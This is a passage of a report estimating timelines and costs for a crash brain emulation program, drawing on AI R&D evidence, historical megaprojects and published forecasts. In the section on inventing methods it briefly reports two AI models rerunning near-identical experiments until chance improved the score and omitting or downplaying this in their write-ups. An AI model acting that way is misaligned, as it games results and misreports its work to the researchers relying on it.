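AI research gives a more direct estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment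 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times fits both estimates, and it is probably generous for neuroscience, since AI research happens almost entirely on computers and the people doing it know the tools better than anyone.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users, according to Udinmwen, used $23,000 a day. If 5,000 researchers in a crash program each used the median amount on 250 days a year, the bill would be $3 billion a year. It would probably fall as chips got cheaper, since hardware could still improve while AI was frozen. People would also get better at using the same models.

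### Inventing methods and running laboratories

The program needs new methods as well as quicker routine work, and the AI systems of 2026 are weak at inventing methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique using 3,000 hours of chip time each. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but only 15 percent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable's produced no real improvement.

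Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. The reruns got only a passing mention in Fable's write-up and none in Sol's. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude from this that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

Misleading results would delay laboratory work more than AI research. An AI researcher who suspects that a result is noise can usually repeat the run within days. A biologist testing a proposed update rule on neurons grown from stem cells would wait one to three months for a new batch to mature, so a program that trusted its AI agents too readily could lose about four months to one false lead. The program would need people, or at least separate agents, to check every important result before anyone built on it.

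Judgement is another weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article explains that developers have made most progress where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because they can then train a model on its own successes. Such training is much harder where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Even at AI companies, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

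There is little direct evidence from neuroscience. The best comes from proofreading, where small models trained on past decisions did far better than the strongest general models. That helps a program that may train specialised models but can't wait for better general ones. Laboratory work is harder to hand over to AI, because a person still has to notice, for example, when a gel made from a model's recipe feels wrong. Schons points out that brain emulation relies on tacit knowledge that people build up over years or decades of hands-on training.

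### Which steps depend on better AI

The table sorts the program's seven steps based on this evidence. The sorting is a judgement, and the column on better AI is the least certain.

| Step | What late-2026 AI can help with | What better AI would speed up | What limits the step regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | grading images of test samples | finding a recipe that suits both preservation and swelling | about 14 minutes after death to begin; animal trials |
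| Cut | control software, scheduling | robots that handle soft gels | days of soaking and setting per block |
| Image | spotting faults, modelling lenses | designing sharp optics with a wide view | faint light from each voxel; microscope production |
| Store | writing data pipelines | safer compression | supply of disks |
| Trace | clear-cut splits and mergers | finding and fixing difficult errors | supply of chips |
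| Model | writing and running simulations | choosing experiments, working out update rules | neurons' growth; recording from living animals |
| Test | running standard comparisons | diagnosing why a model fails | months of watching animals and emulations learn |

Better AI could save the most money in tracing, because almost all of that work happens on a computer. At PATHFINDER's projected speed, proofreading a human brain would still cost $230–450 billion. Training works well on this kind of problem because engineers can check the software's output against neurons that people have already corrected. The program could therefore achieve much of the saving without better general models, as long as the rules of the pause let it train specialised ones.

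Better AI would save the most time in modelling. If working out the update rules takes ten four-month rounds of experiments, better AI might choose the experiments well enough to need only four rounds, which would save two years. The general models of 2026 are little help in choosing experiments that well.

Better AI would speed up imaging mostly before factories start making the microscopes. Saving a year on lens design would bring the whole scan forward by a year, but after that the pace depends on how fast people can build the microscopes. Staining has a similar limit, because even a robot that worked all night would have to wait for the chemicals to work.

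### How much faster the whole program could go

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction p of the original time stays fixed and the rest gets s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/s)

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/p, however large s becomes. If physical work takes 40 percent of a program's time, speeding up the rest can't make the program more than 2.5 times as fast.

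Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that a program would take 20 years without AI. The table shows how long it would take if AI sped up the non-physical work by different amounts.

| Speed-up of non-physical work | 20% physical | 40% physical | 60% physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 15.4 years | 16.6 years | 17.7 years |
| 2 times | 12 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 10 times | 5.6 years | 9.2 years | 12.8 years |
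| unlimited | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |

The first two rows roughly correspond to frozen AI. If 40 percent of the work were physical, the program would take 14 to 17 years, compared with 8 years if AI could do everything else instantly. A freeze would then add at most six to nine years. The delay would be longer if physical work were a smaller share of the total, but nobody has measured that share.

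The formula also assumes that the physical work takes a fixed amount of time, which underestimates how much strong AI could help. If strong AI cut ten rounds of experiments to four, the physical work would take less time, and a program could speed up by more than the 2.5-fold limit. Crash funding would also shorten the physical work by paying for more microscopes. But many steps overlap, and speeding up a step that isn't holding up the others would not finish the program sooner.

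### Estimates that assume stronger AI

Isaak Freeman, a brain emulation researcher, has suggested "maybe" $10 billion and under ten years for a human emulation, if capable AI researchers are available. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety estimates roughly a year from the arrival of superintelligence, or six months if nearly everything works the first time. The memo treats tracing as almost free and assumes that AI can work out the update rules quickly, perhaps largely by simulation. It still allows time for neurons to mature, for tests on a mouse, and for the scan.

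Schons accepts that AI will greatly speed up some parts of the work but doubts that the gains will multiply through a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast many of those steps can go. The doubt is correct with respect to time, because the times of consecutive steps add up. If AI made each of twelve consecutive steps twice as fast, the program would take half as long. If AI left one long step untouched, the gain would be smaller.

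Reliability is different because the chances of success at each step multiply. If each of 30 steps had a 95 percent chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them would is 21 percent. Raising each step to 99 percent would bring that to 74 percent. An AI that prevented mistakes could therefore save many repeated experiments, even if it didn't make any of them faster. Preventing failures might be one of the ways much better AI would help most, although Schons mentions failure modes as a reason to doubt AI's effect.

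The gap between Schons and the memo depends on how much of the work is unavoidably physical. If a program would take 25 years without strong AI and one year with it, the unavoidable physical work can take at most 4 percent of the original time. That seems too low unless AI also transforms manufacturing. A one-year scan needs about 16,000 microscopes ready at the start. If a factory doubled its output every year, as in the earlier schedule, the same scan would not finish until the end of the sixth year.

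If AI stays at its late-2026 level, the memo's one-year estimate is useful only as a rough minimum for the physical work. Growing the neurons would still take months and the scan a year or more, but years of human-led research would come between them. The main condition of Freeman's estimate would no longer hold. Even if the design were settled on the first day, building the microscopes and imaging the brain would take about six of the ten years with the faster optics that developers hope for, and more than eight with the best existing optics. The $10 billion is also the bottom of the cost range for expansion imaging alone.

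Schons's dates change least, because he never counted on AI to do the research. He expects software to take over nearly all proofreading within a few years. That remains possible if engineers can still train specialised networks, and probably also if only large training runs are limited. If engineers can use only the networks of 2026, his cost estimates for the mouse and the human would have to rise.

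## What earlier crash programs cost and how long they took

Without more advanced AI, a program would have to speed up work by spending more money and hiring more people, as earlier crash programs did. The two most famous, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output in its peak year, and both finished close to their target dates. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year. The European Union's Human Brain Project, an earlier attempt at brain simulation, spent about €600 million over ten years without producing the simulation its founder had promised.

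| Program | Planned time | Actual time | Cost (2025 dollars) | Peak-year share of the economy | Peak workforce | Science at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 years (1942–44) | 3.5 years | about $33 billion | 0.4% | 125,000 | fission known, production methods untested |
| Apollo | under 9 years | 8 years | $150–310 billion | 0.4% | about 410,000 | rocketry known, the Moon's surface not |
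| Human Genome Project | 15 years | 13 years | about $7.5 billion (US share) | 0.004% | thousands | a working but slow method |
| Large Hadron Collider | about 10 years | 15 years | about $10 billion | under 0.01% | 2,500 staff, 12,000 outside scientists | mostly settled |
| International Space Station | about 10 years | 27 years | about $150 billion | about 0.03% | no good count | mostly settled |
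| ITER fusion reactor | 10 years | at least 28 years | over $25 billion | under 0.01% | about 1,000 direct staff | partly settled |

The figures in the last three rows are the roughest, because many countries shared the cost and often paid in equipment. The collider's cost and staffing come from Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, and the station's cost from Space Odyssey Hub's *Top 10 Most Expensive Space Missions Ever*. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put ITER's cost at $65 billion, a figure the project rejects.

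### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The first estimate for the atomic bomb was $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much, but it tested a bomb only about seven months behind schedule. Its managers kept close to the schedule by funding several approaches at once. They made both uranium and plutonium, and when their first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, a team was already working on another. A brain emulation program could likewise develop electron, light and X-ray microscopes in parallel.

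Monthly spending on the Manhattan Project rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944, according to accounts that the historian Stan Norris posted under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). The workforce reached 125,310 people 22 months after the project had been little more than a plan. But most of them built or ran factories. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and its related sites employed a couple of thousand at most.

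The factories also lost workers quickly. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, four times the peak workforce. At the Oak Ridge uranium plants, 6.6 percent of the operating staff left in an average month. If an emulation program lost trained technicians at that rate, fewer than a fifth of any group of them would remain after two years.

Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what they count and how they adjust for inflation. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars using a price index for space projects. The Congressional Research Service counts only $19.4 billion, or about $150 billion after adjusting for general inflation. Share of the economy is a safer measure for comparing programs from different eras.

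Apollo's budget rose tenfold in its first few years and peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). The peak came in 1966, three years before the first landing, so engineers had money while they were still solving the hard problems. The number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

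NASA also spent about $12 billion on 21 robotic missions to the Moon. At the outset, some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into its surface. Work on worms, flies and mice is the closest equivalent in brain emulation. It would likewise cost a small part of the total and could show that the main plan won't work.

Artemis, NASA's current Moon program, is due to make its first landing in 2028, eleven years after it began, and Dreier expects it to have spent about $105 billion by then. Apollo took eight years and about $290 billion, so it spent nearly three times as much to land three years sooner. The comparison is rough because Artemis started with decades of experience and much existing equipment, and its landing date may slip.

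A large budget does not guarantee a result. Between 1974 and 2008 the US government spent $118 billion on energy research, more than the $98 billion the Congressional Research Service gives for Apollo (both in 2008 dollars). The energy research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell in a market, whereas Apollo had one goal and one customer. An emulation program would need to choose one of the three finishing lines at the start, because a generic emulation that can't learn and a copy of a particular person require different donors, stains and experiments.

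### The genome project

People who want to map brains most often cite the Human Genome Project, which sequenced the chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA from 1990 to 2003. It finished two years early. Its planners had expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, according to *Human Genome Project* by NHGRI, the US institute that led much of the work.

The United States spent $3.7 billion on the Human Genome Project from 1990 to 2003, counting both the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. That is about $3.1 billion in 1991 dollars, almost exactly the project's budget, which is rare. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the NIH's cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, which suggests that the project came in under budget, but the yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $2.7 billion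 for the NIH without any adjustment for inflation.

Only a small fraction of the Human Genome Project's money paid for sequencing human DNA. The rest went to better methods, software, ethics, studies of disease, and the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast, worms and flies. When scientists announced a working draft of the human genome in June 2000, Pihl-Carey reported that it had cost about $300 million worldwide.

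The draft was cheap because the laboratories waited for sequencing to get cheaper. In 1990, sequencing cost as much as $10 a base, or about $30 billion for the 3 billion bases of the human genome. By 2002 it cost about 9 cents a base, or less than $300 million for the genome. Eight years into the project, the laboratories had finished less than a tenth of the human sequence, and they did most of the rest quickly once the machines were good enough. A crash program for the brain would also have to choose between scanning early at a high price and waiting for better microscopes.

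Sequencing costs fell even faster after the project ended. Sequencing one person's genome cost about $7 million in late 2007 and about $7,000 in late 2012, a thousandfold fall in five years. Mapping a mouse brain for the promised $100 million would require the cost per neuron to fall 700-fold over a similar period, and genome sequencing provides at least one precedent for a fall of that size.

There are two reasons to doubt that brain mapping will repeat it. First, companies developed the new sequencing machines because thousands of laboratories and hospitals would buy them, but very few customers want a connectome. Second, the new machines read DNA in very short pieces, which software could put in order by comparing them with the finished human genome. This works because any two people's DNA is nearly identical. Wiring differs far more between brains, so the first human connectome would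 be much less help in assembling the second.

#### What Celera's competition did

In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome before the public project did. According to Sulston's *The Common Thread* (2002), Perkin-Elmer provided $300 million or more, and its subsidiary made the sequencing machines that nearly all genome laboratories used. That September the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to the end of 2003. BioCentury's *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998) reported that the timing looked like a response to private rivals, although the decision followed a year-and-a-half review.

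Celera and the public project both announced drafts of the human genome in June 2000, and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called the race a dead heat. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* reported that Celera had used the public project's data in its own assembly. Yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* says critics argued that Celera could not have finished in three years without that data.

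Celera probably sped up the public project, though by two years at most. The project's leaders had already revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because of unexpected progress, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. US funding rose by only 19 percent between 1998 and 2000, although Wellcome roughly doubled its support, so much of the gain must have come from faster machines and from concentrating on a draft. A rival could similarly speed up an emulation program during imaging and tracing, when both sides could measure progress in finished cubic millimetres. A rival would help less with modelling, which has no agreed measure of progress.

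#### Where the analogy fails

Scientists knew that the genome project had to produce a string of about 3 billion letters, each one of four, and they could measure how close they were. The National Human Genome Research Institute defined a draft as covering about 90 percent of the genome at 99.9 percent accuracy, and a finished sequence as covering more than 95 percent at 99.99 percent. The sequence that the project called essentially complete in 2003 still covered only 92 percent of the genome. It left out repetitive stretches that no method could then read, and researchers didn't fill the last gaps until 2022.

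The missing 8 percent of the genome did little harm, because a biologist can study one gene without having all the others. A brain emulation has to run as a whole, and nobody knows how many wiring errors it could tolerate. The genome sequence also combined DNA from 20 people, with 70 percent coming from one of them. A generic emulation would combine data from many brains too, but the pieces might not work together.

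More importantly, the Human Genome Project only had to sequence the genome. The equivalent of emulating a brain would have been to build a working human cell from that sequence, which nobody has done. The project is therefore a reasonable guide to imaging and tracing, which also start from methods that work but are slow. It is almost no help in estimating how long it would take to find a structure-to-function model or the update rules.

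### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two earlier projects tried to turn brain data into a working model. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a detailed simulation of a rodent's brain. In 2009 he said a simulation of a human brain would be possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex. They had no map of the synapses, so they inferred the wiring from statistical rules and from where the neurons' branches passed close to one another. The project closed at the end of 2024. Its larger models reached 4.2 million neurons, according to Schons, or about 2 percent of a rat's brain.

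In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's proposal for the much larger Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. He had promised a simulation of the whole human brain by the end of the project. In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter that eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. They objected that the goals were too narrow, that the leaders had dropped a large part of the research on cognition, and that the people deciding how to spend the money were also receiving it. Many also thought the attempt was premature, because nobody knew enough about how neurons' properties and connections produce behaviour to build such a model or to tell whether it was right.

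A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and aims. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million, two-thirds of it from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services for neuroscientists, two kinds of brain-inspired computer and thousands of papers.

Schons argues that conditions are very different now, because researchers have complete insect connectomes, much richer recordings and several prototype models. Schons also thinks people who talk of failure overlook years of useful progress. The first point is fair, because the Human Brain Project tried to simulate a brain that nobody had mapped, and it put far more effort into organising existing data than into collecting the measurements it lacked. It also had only about €60 million a year, so we can infer little from it about what a large program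 that began with measurement could do.

But the critics' main scientific objection still stands, since there is no tested rule for predicting how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure. Markram's ten years also passed without an emulation of a mouse, let alone a human, which shows how unreliable dates can be when they come from the people proposing a project.

### How far large projects usually overrun

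In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. His team, which included an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the curriculum.

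Reference class forecasting corrects a project's estimate using the records of similar past projects. A planner looks up how far each one missed its original estimate and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportions. The planner should then change the result only where there is good evidence that the new project differs from the earlier ones. The method works because planners usually imagine a project going as intended, while the records include the effects of everything that went wrong.

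Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, has collected results from more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent met their targets for both cost and time. Some types of project overran much more than others:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by at least 50% | Average overrun in that share |
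|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% | 427% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Average overruns can be misleading. If 18 percent of computing projects overran by an average of 447 percent, the other 82 percent must have come in about 9 percent under budget on average. A computing project is therefore likely to finish close to its budget, but it has a substantial chance of a very large overrun. Large overruns are more common in aerospace projects, but they are smaller.

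Delays tend to be smaller than cost overruns. In a study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the average dam cost almost twice its estimate but took only 44 percent longer than planned. Based on past British projects, the British Treasury suggests adding 10 to 200 percent to the estimated cost of new equipment and development projects and 10 to 54 percent to the estimated time.

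No single class of project fits a brain emulation program. Flyvbjerg finds that projects made of many identical parts do best because workers improve with each one, which is why solar farms rarely overrun. Imaging 1.2 million similar blocks on thousands of identical microscopes should eventually resemble building a solar farm, although the first few hundred blocks will go much less smoothly. The tracing software belongs with computing projects, which occasionally go disastrously wrong.

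The modelling may not succeed at all, and overruns don't measure that risk because a project that never finishes has no final cost to compare with its estimate. Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and OpenWorm all set out to build working brains from biological data, and none reached its original goal. Three cases are too few to give a probability, but they are a reason to forecast the chance of success separately from the completion date.

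The first-of-a-kind science projects in the opening table are the closest comparison for the program as a whole. The ratio of actual to planned time was about 0.9 for the genome project and for Apollo, 1.2 for the bomb, 1.5 for the collider, 2.7 for the station and at least 2.8 for ITER. The median is roughly 1.3 to 1.4. This is probably too favourable, because the list contains only projects that governments kept funding. The US Congress cancelled another collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to around $11 billion.

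### Why money buys less and less speed

Money speeds up a job most when the work divides into independent pieces, as imaging does. It helps less when steps must be done in order, such as testing a mouse model before choosing the stains for a human brain. Funding several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, reduces the risk of getting stuck on any one step, but the step still takes at least as long as the fastest approach.

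There are also very few people to hire. Fewer than 500 work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that including neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software brings the total to under 5,000. In their web summary, they describe the people focused specifically on emulation as few enough to fit in one workshop room, so 500 may be too high. Schons counts about 125 contributors to OpenWorm over a decade, about 100 names on the MICrONS mouse project and about 300 members of FlyWire, compared with thousands of scientists for the genome project.

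If each trained person can teach one newcomer at a time and training takes two years, the workforce doubles every two years. At that rate, 500 people would become 4,000 after six years and 16,000 after ten. The workforce of Apollo's contractors grew faster, by about 60 percent a year, which would turn 500 people into 5,000 in five years. But Apollo could recruit engineers who already built aircraft and missiles. Brain emulation has no industry of that size to recruit from, though it could hire optical engineers, chemists and programmers for the parts of the work that resemble their old jobs.

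Adding people also makes coordination harder. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the people who have to train them, and every extra person adds more people to consult. In a team of n people, the number of pairs who might need to talk is

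n(n − 1) ÷ 2

which is 45 for a team of ten and 499,500 for a team of a thousand. Good management divides a project so that most pairs never need to talk. This is easier for microscope crews than for a group trying to work out why a simulated mouse can't remember a maze.

Researchers also duplicate one another's work, and the best people usually join first. Economists often represent this by assuming that the pace of research grows with the number of researchers L as L^λ, where λ is less than 1. As in Amdahl's law, some steps take a fixed time S. If the rest would take R years with the present workforce, the total time is

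T = S + R ÷ m^λ

where m is the number of times larger the workforce becomes. Nobody has measured these values for brain emulation. For illustration, take S as 6 years, R as 40 years and λ as 0.5:

| Workforce compared with today | Total time |
|---|---|
| the same | 46 years |
| 4 times | 26 years |
| 16 times | 16 years |
| 100 times | 10 years |
| 400 times | 8 years |

In this example, the first fourfold increase saves 20 years, while the last one, from 100 to 400 times, saves only two. Because the field is so small today, early funding should speed it up a great deal. The table assumes that the extra people arrive fully trained on the first day, so a real program would take longer.

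How projects are funded also matters. Many connectomics projects depend on grants shared by several universities, and people with other duties do much of the work. Schons reports that OpenWorm relied on other scientists' data and could not decide what they measured next. A central institute could plan recording, imaging and modelling together, and offer careers long enough to keep the people it trained. The genome project moved its work into a modest number of large centres to cut costs.

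### Whether enough money exists

Worldwide funding for basic neuroscience has averaged only about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They think a human emulation would eventually need a coalition of governments, charities and companies, with a budget of $10 billion or more.

A brain emulation program that cost $100 billion over ten years would be small compared with current spending on AI. It would need $10 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital projects in 2025. Those four companies spent roughly $400 billion, most of it on AI data centres, and planned to spend considerably more in 2026. Their 2025 spending was about 1.3 percent of US economic output, three times Apollo's share in its peak year. The emulation program's share would be about 0.03 percent, similar to the space station's.

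A pause on frontier AI might free some of this money, along with chips and machine-learning engineers with skills close to those tracing requires. But investors would not move the money to emulation on their own, because they pay for data centres in the expectation of customers for AI, and a human brain emulation would have nothing to sell for many years. Governments would therefore have to pay for most of the program, as they did for every project in the opening table, and keep paying through several changes of leadership. Apollo's funding started to fall three years before anyone landed on the Moon, which did no harm because the most expensive development was nearly over. A similar cut would do more harm to an emulation program, because the human scan, one of its largest costs, would come near the end.

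## Estimates for the whole program

Since 2008, researchers have published estimates of when human brain emulation would be achieved and what it would cost in total. Most of their dates fall between the 2040s and the end of the century. The estimates are hard to compare because some count only the computer, some assume today's small budgets, and some rely on AI that doesn't exist yet.

### The 2008 roadmap

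Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives dates only for hardware. For each level of detail, they estimated how much computing power emulating a human brain would need and when that much would cost $1 million. They used two price trends, in which the price of computing fell tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. They also considered a "Manhattan project" that would spend $1 billion on its computer and so get it 11 to 19 years sooner.

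| What the model tracks | Operations a second | Year at $1 million (ordinary / supercomputer trend) | Year at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 / 2019 | 2023 / 2008 |
| Electrical activity in compartments of each cell | 10²² | 2068 / 2033 | 2049 / 2022 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 2087 / 2044 | 2068 / 2033 |
| Proteins in each compartment | 10²⁶ | 2093 / 2048 | 2074 / 2037 |

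Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second row is detailed enough, and that emulations of simple mammals could come one or two decades earlier.

The trend for ordinary computers has held up well over 18 years. It implies that 10¹⁸ operations a second should cost about $230 million in late 2026. An H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on the kind of arithmetic brain models use, so reaching 10¹⁸ would take about 15,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $450 million, about twice the forecast. The supercomputer trend implies a price of about $7,000, which is too low by a factor of about 60,000.

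Brain models also seem to need less computing than the roadmap assumed. djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for neurons with five compartments each, about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for a comparable level of detail. The savings mentioned earlier reduce this to 10¹⁸ or less. Its central estimate is 20,000 chips, which would cost about $600 million to buy, so a billion-dollar project could already afford them.

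The roadmap was less accurate about what would limit progress. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and funding for scanning facilities, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Eighteen years later, nobody has emulated even the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of good experimental data the main barrier. The roadmap's mid-century date is therefore best read as an estimate only of when computers will be powerful enough.

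The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) found no comprehensive evaluation of the field in the 15 years after the roadmap, but two shorter papers considered when emulation might arrive. In 2013, Eth, Foust and Whale examined the prospects for emulation by 2063 and judged success the most likely of their four scenarios. In 2014, Sandberg published a statistical model of the timing.

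### Sandberg's statistical model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the date by simulating 100,000 possible futures. For each one, the program drew random values for the things nobody knows:

- The level of detail comes from a bell curve centred on models of electrical activity within cells. It determines how much computing the emulation needs.
- The budget for the computer lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
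- The price of computing follows an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of historical prices, so it falls for decades and then levels off.
- Serious work on scanning starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014, with every year equally likely.
- Scanning then takes a time drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. The program turns negative values positive.
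- Learning to turn a scan into a working model takes a time drawn from a wider curve, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

T = the latest of (T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Among the model's futures in which emulation succeeded, a quarter had an emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent had one before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became cheap enough. Sandberg says that the model largely combines his own guesses and leaves out the possibility that emulation cannot work.

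The dates depend heavily on the curve assumed for computing prices. An earlier version of the model used different price data and gave a median of 2059. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the S-shaped curve makes computing reach a minimum price by about 2040. Sandberg tried a curve with no minimum, which delayed the median to 2115 because it followed the slower long-term trend in prices.

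Several of these inputs are now out of date. Hardware, which arrived last in most of the simulated futures, is nearly good enough already. A crash program would also start immediately rather than at a random date before 2044. The budget covers only computing, although scanning and tracing would cost far more.

Without the hardware requirement, and with work starting in January 2027, the model gives a median wait of 24 years, until 2051. This assumes that the time for neuroscience has the same 10-year mean as the time for scanning. A quarter of the futures succeed within 15 years and three-quarters within 37. Scanning alone would have a median of only about 10.5 years, so most of the remaining delay comes from Sandberg's guess about neuroscience. He doubted that anyone could estimate that input well, because researchers would learn what kind of problem it was only after making a lot of progress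 on it.

### Recent estimates

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. Schons calls this optimistic and says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The estimates therefore range from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, and from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

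The same essay puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, which is more than its estimate for the whole emulation, even though an emulation needs a connectome. The two figures probably use equipment prices from different years. The connectome estimate assumes current prices for microscopes, storage and other equipment, while the emulation would come about 20 years later. For $100 billion to fall to $30 billion by then, costs would have to halve about every 12 years. That is a reasonable assumption, since the cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years since 1986. But a crash program would buy much of its equipment sooner, so it would benefit less from falling prices.

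Zanichelli and colleagues also use $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome in their web summary. They project a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, nearly three decades ahead of the historical trend. They place the $10 billion coalition for a human emulation "in about a decade or more". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says only that human emulation is probably a few decades away.

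djbinder's memo gives several prices for scanning a human brain. Besides the $100 billion for electron microscopes and the $4 billion for light microscopes that nobody has yet built, it mentions around $1 billion if the work is spread over three to five years. By djbinder's own account, an AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed calculations.

| Estimate | When | Cost | What it covers | Funding and AI |
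|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | before 2050 | $1 million to $1 billion | the computer only | computers keep getting cheaper |
| Sandberg | median 2064 | $1 million to $1 billion | date for everything, cost for the computer only | serious work starts between 2014 and 2044 |
| Schons | late 2040s to late 2090s | tens to hundreds of billions | generic emulation | large investment; AI speeds up some steps |
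| Zanichelli and colleagues | a decade or more before a large project | $10 billion or more | human emulation | international coalition |
| djbinder | mid-2040s at the earliest | about $1–100 billion for the scan | generic emulation that probably can't learn | modest funding; no human-level AI |
| Isaak Freeman | under ten years | "maybe" $10 billion | human emulation | capable AI researchers |

None of these estimates combines crash funding with AI held at its late-2026 level.

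### A worked schedule

The schedule and budget below are this reference's own calculations for a crash program that starts in January 2027 and builds a generic emulation that learns. They assume that general AI models don't improve, but that engineers may still train specialised networks. Each input is labelled as measured, published (somebody else's estimate) or assumed. Readers who prefer other inputs can try the Guesstimator, a free cost model from Zanichelli and colleagues that documents every formula.

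| Years | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-animal emulation that learns | 5 | 8 | 15 | 5 and 8 within published range; 15 assumed |
| Mouse emulation | 4 | 7 | 15 | assumed, guided by published dates |
| Human scan | 7.5 | 10.5 | 15 | published or measured microscope speeds; assumed factory output |
| Tracing after the last images | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | assumed |
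| Fitting and testing the human model | 2 | 4 | 8 | assumed |
| **Total if nothing overlaps** | **20** | **31** | **56** | |
| Saved by overlapping steps | 5 | 8 | 8 | assumed |
| **Planned time** | **15** | **23** | **48** | |
| **After a typical overrun** | **15** | **31** | **48** | measured, from past projects |
| **Finishing date** | **2042** | **2058** | **2075** | |

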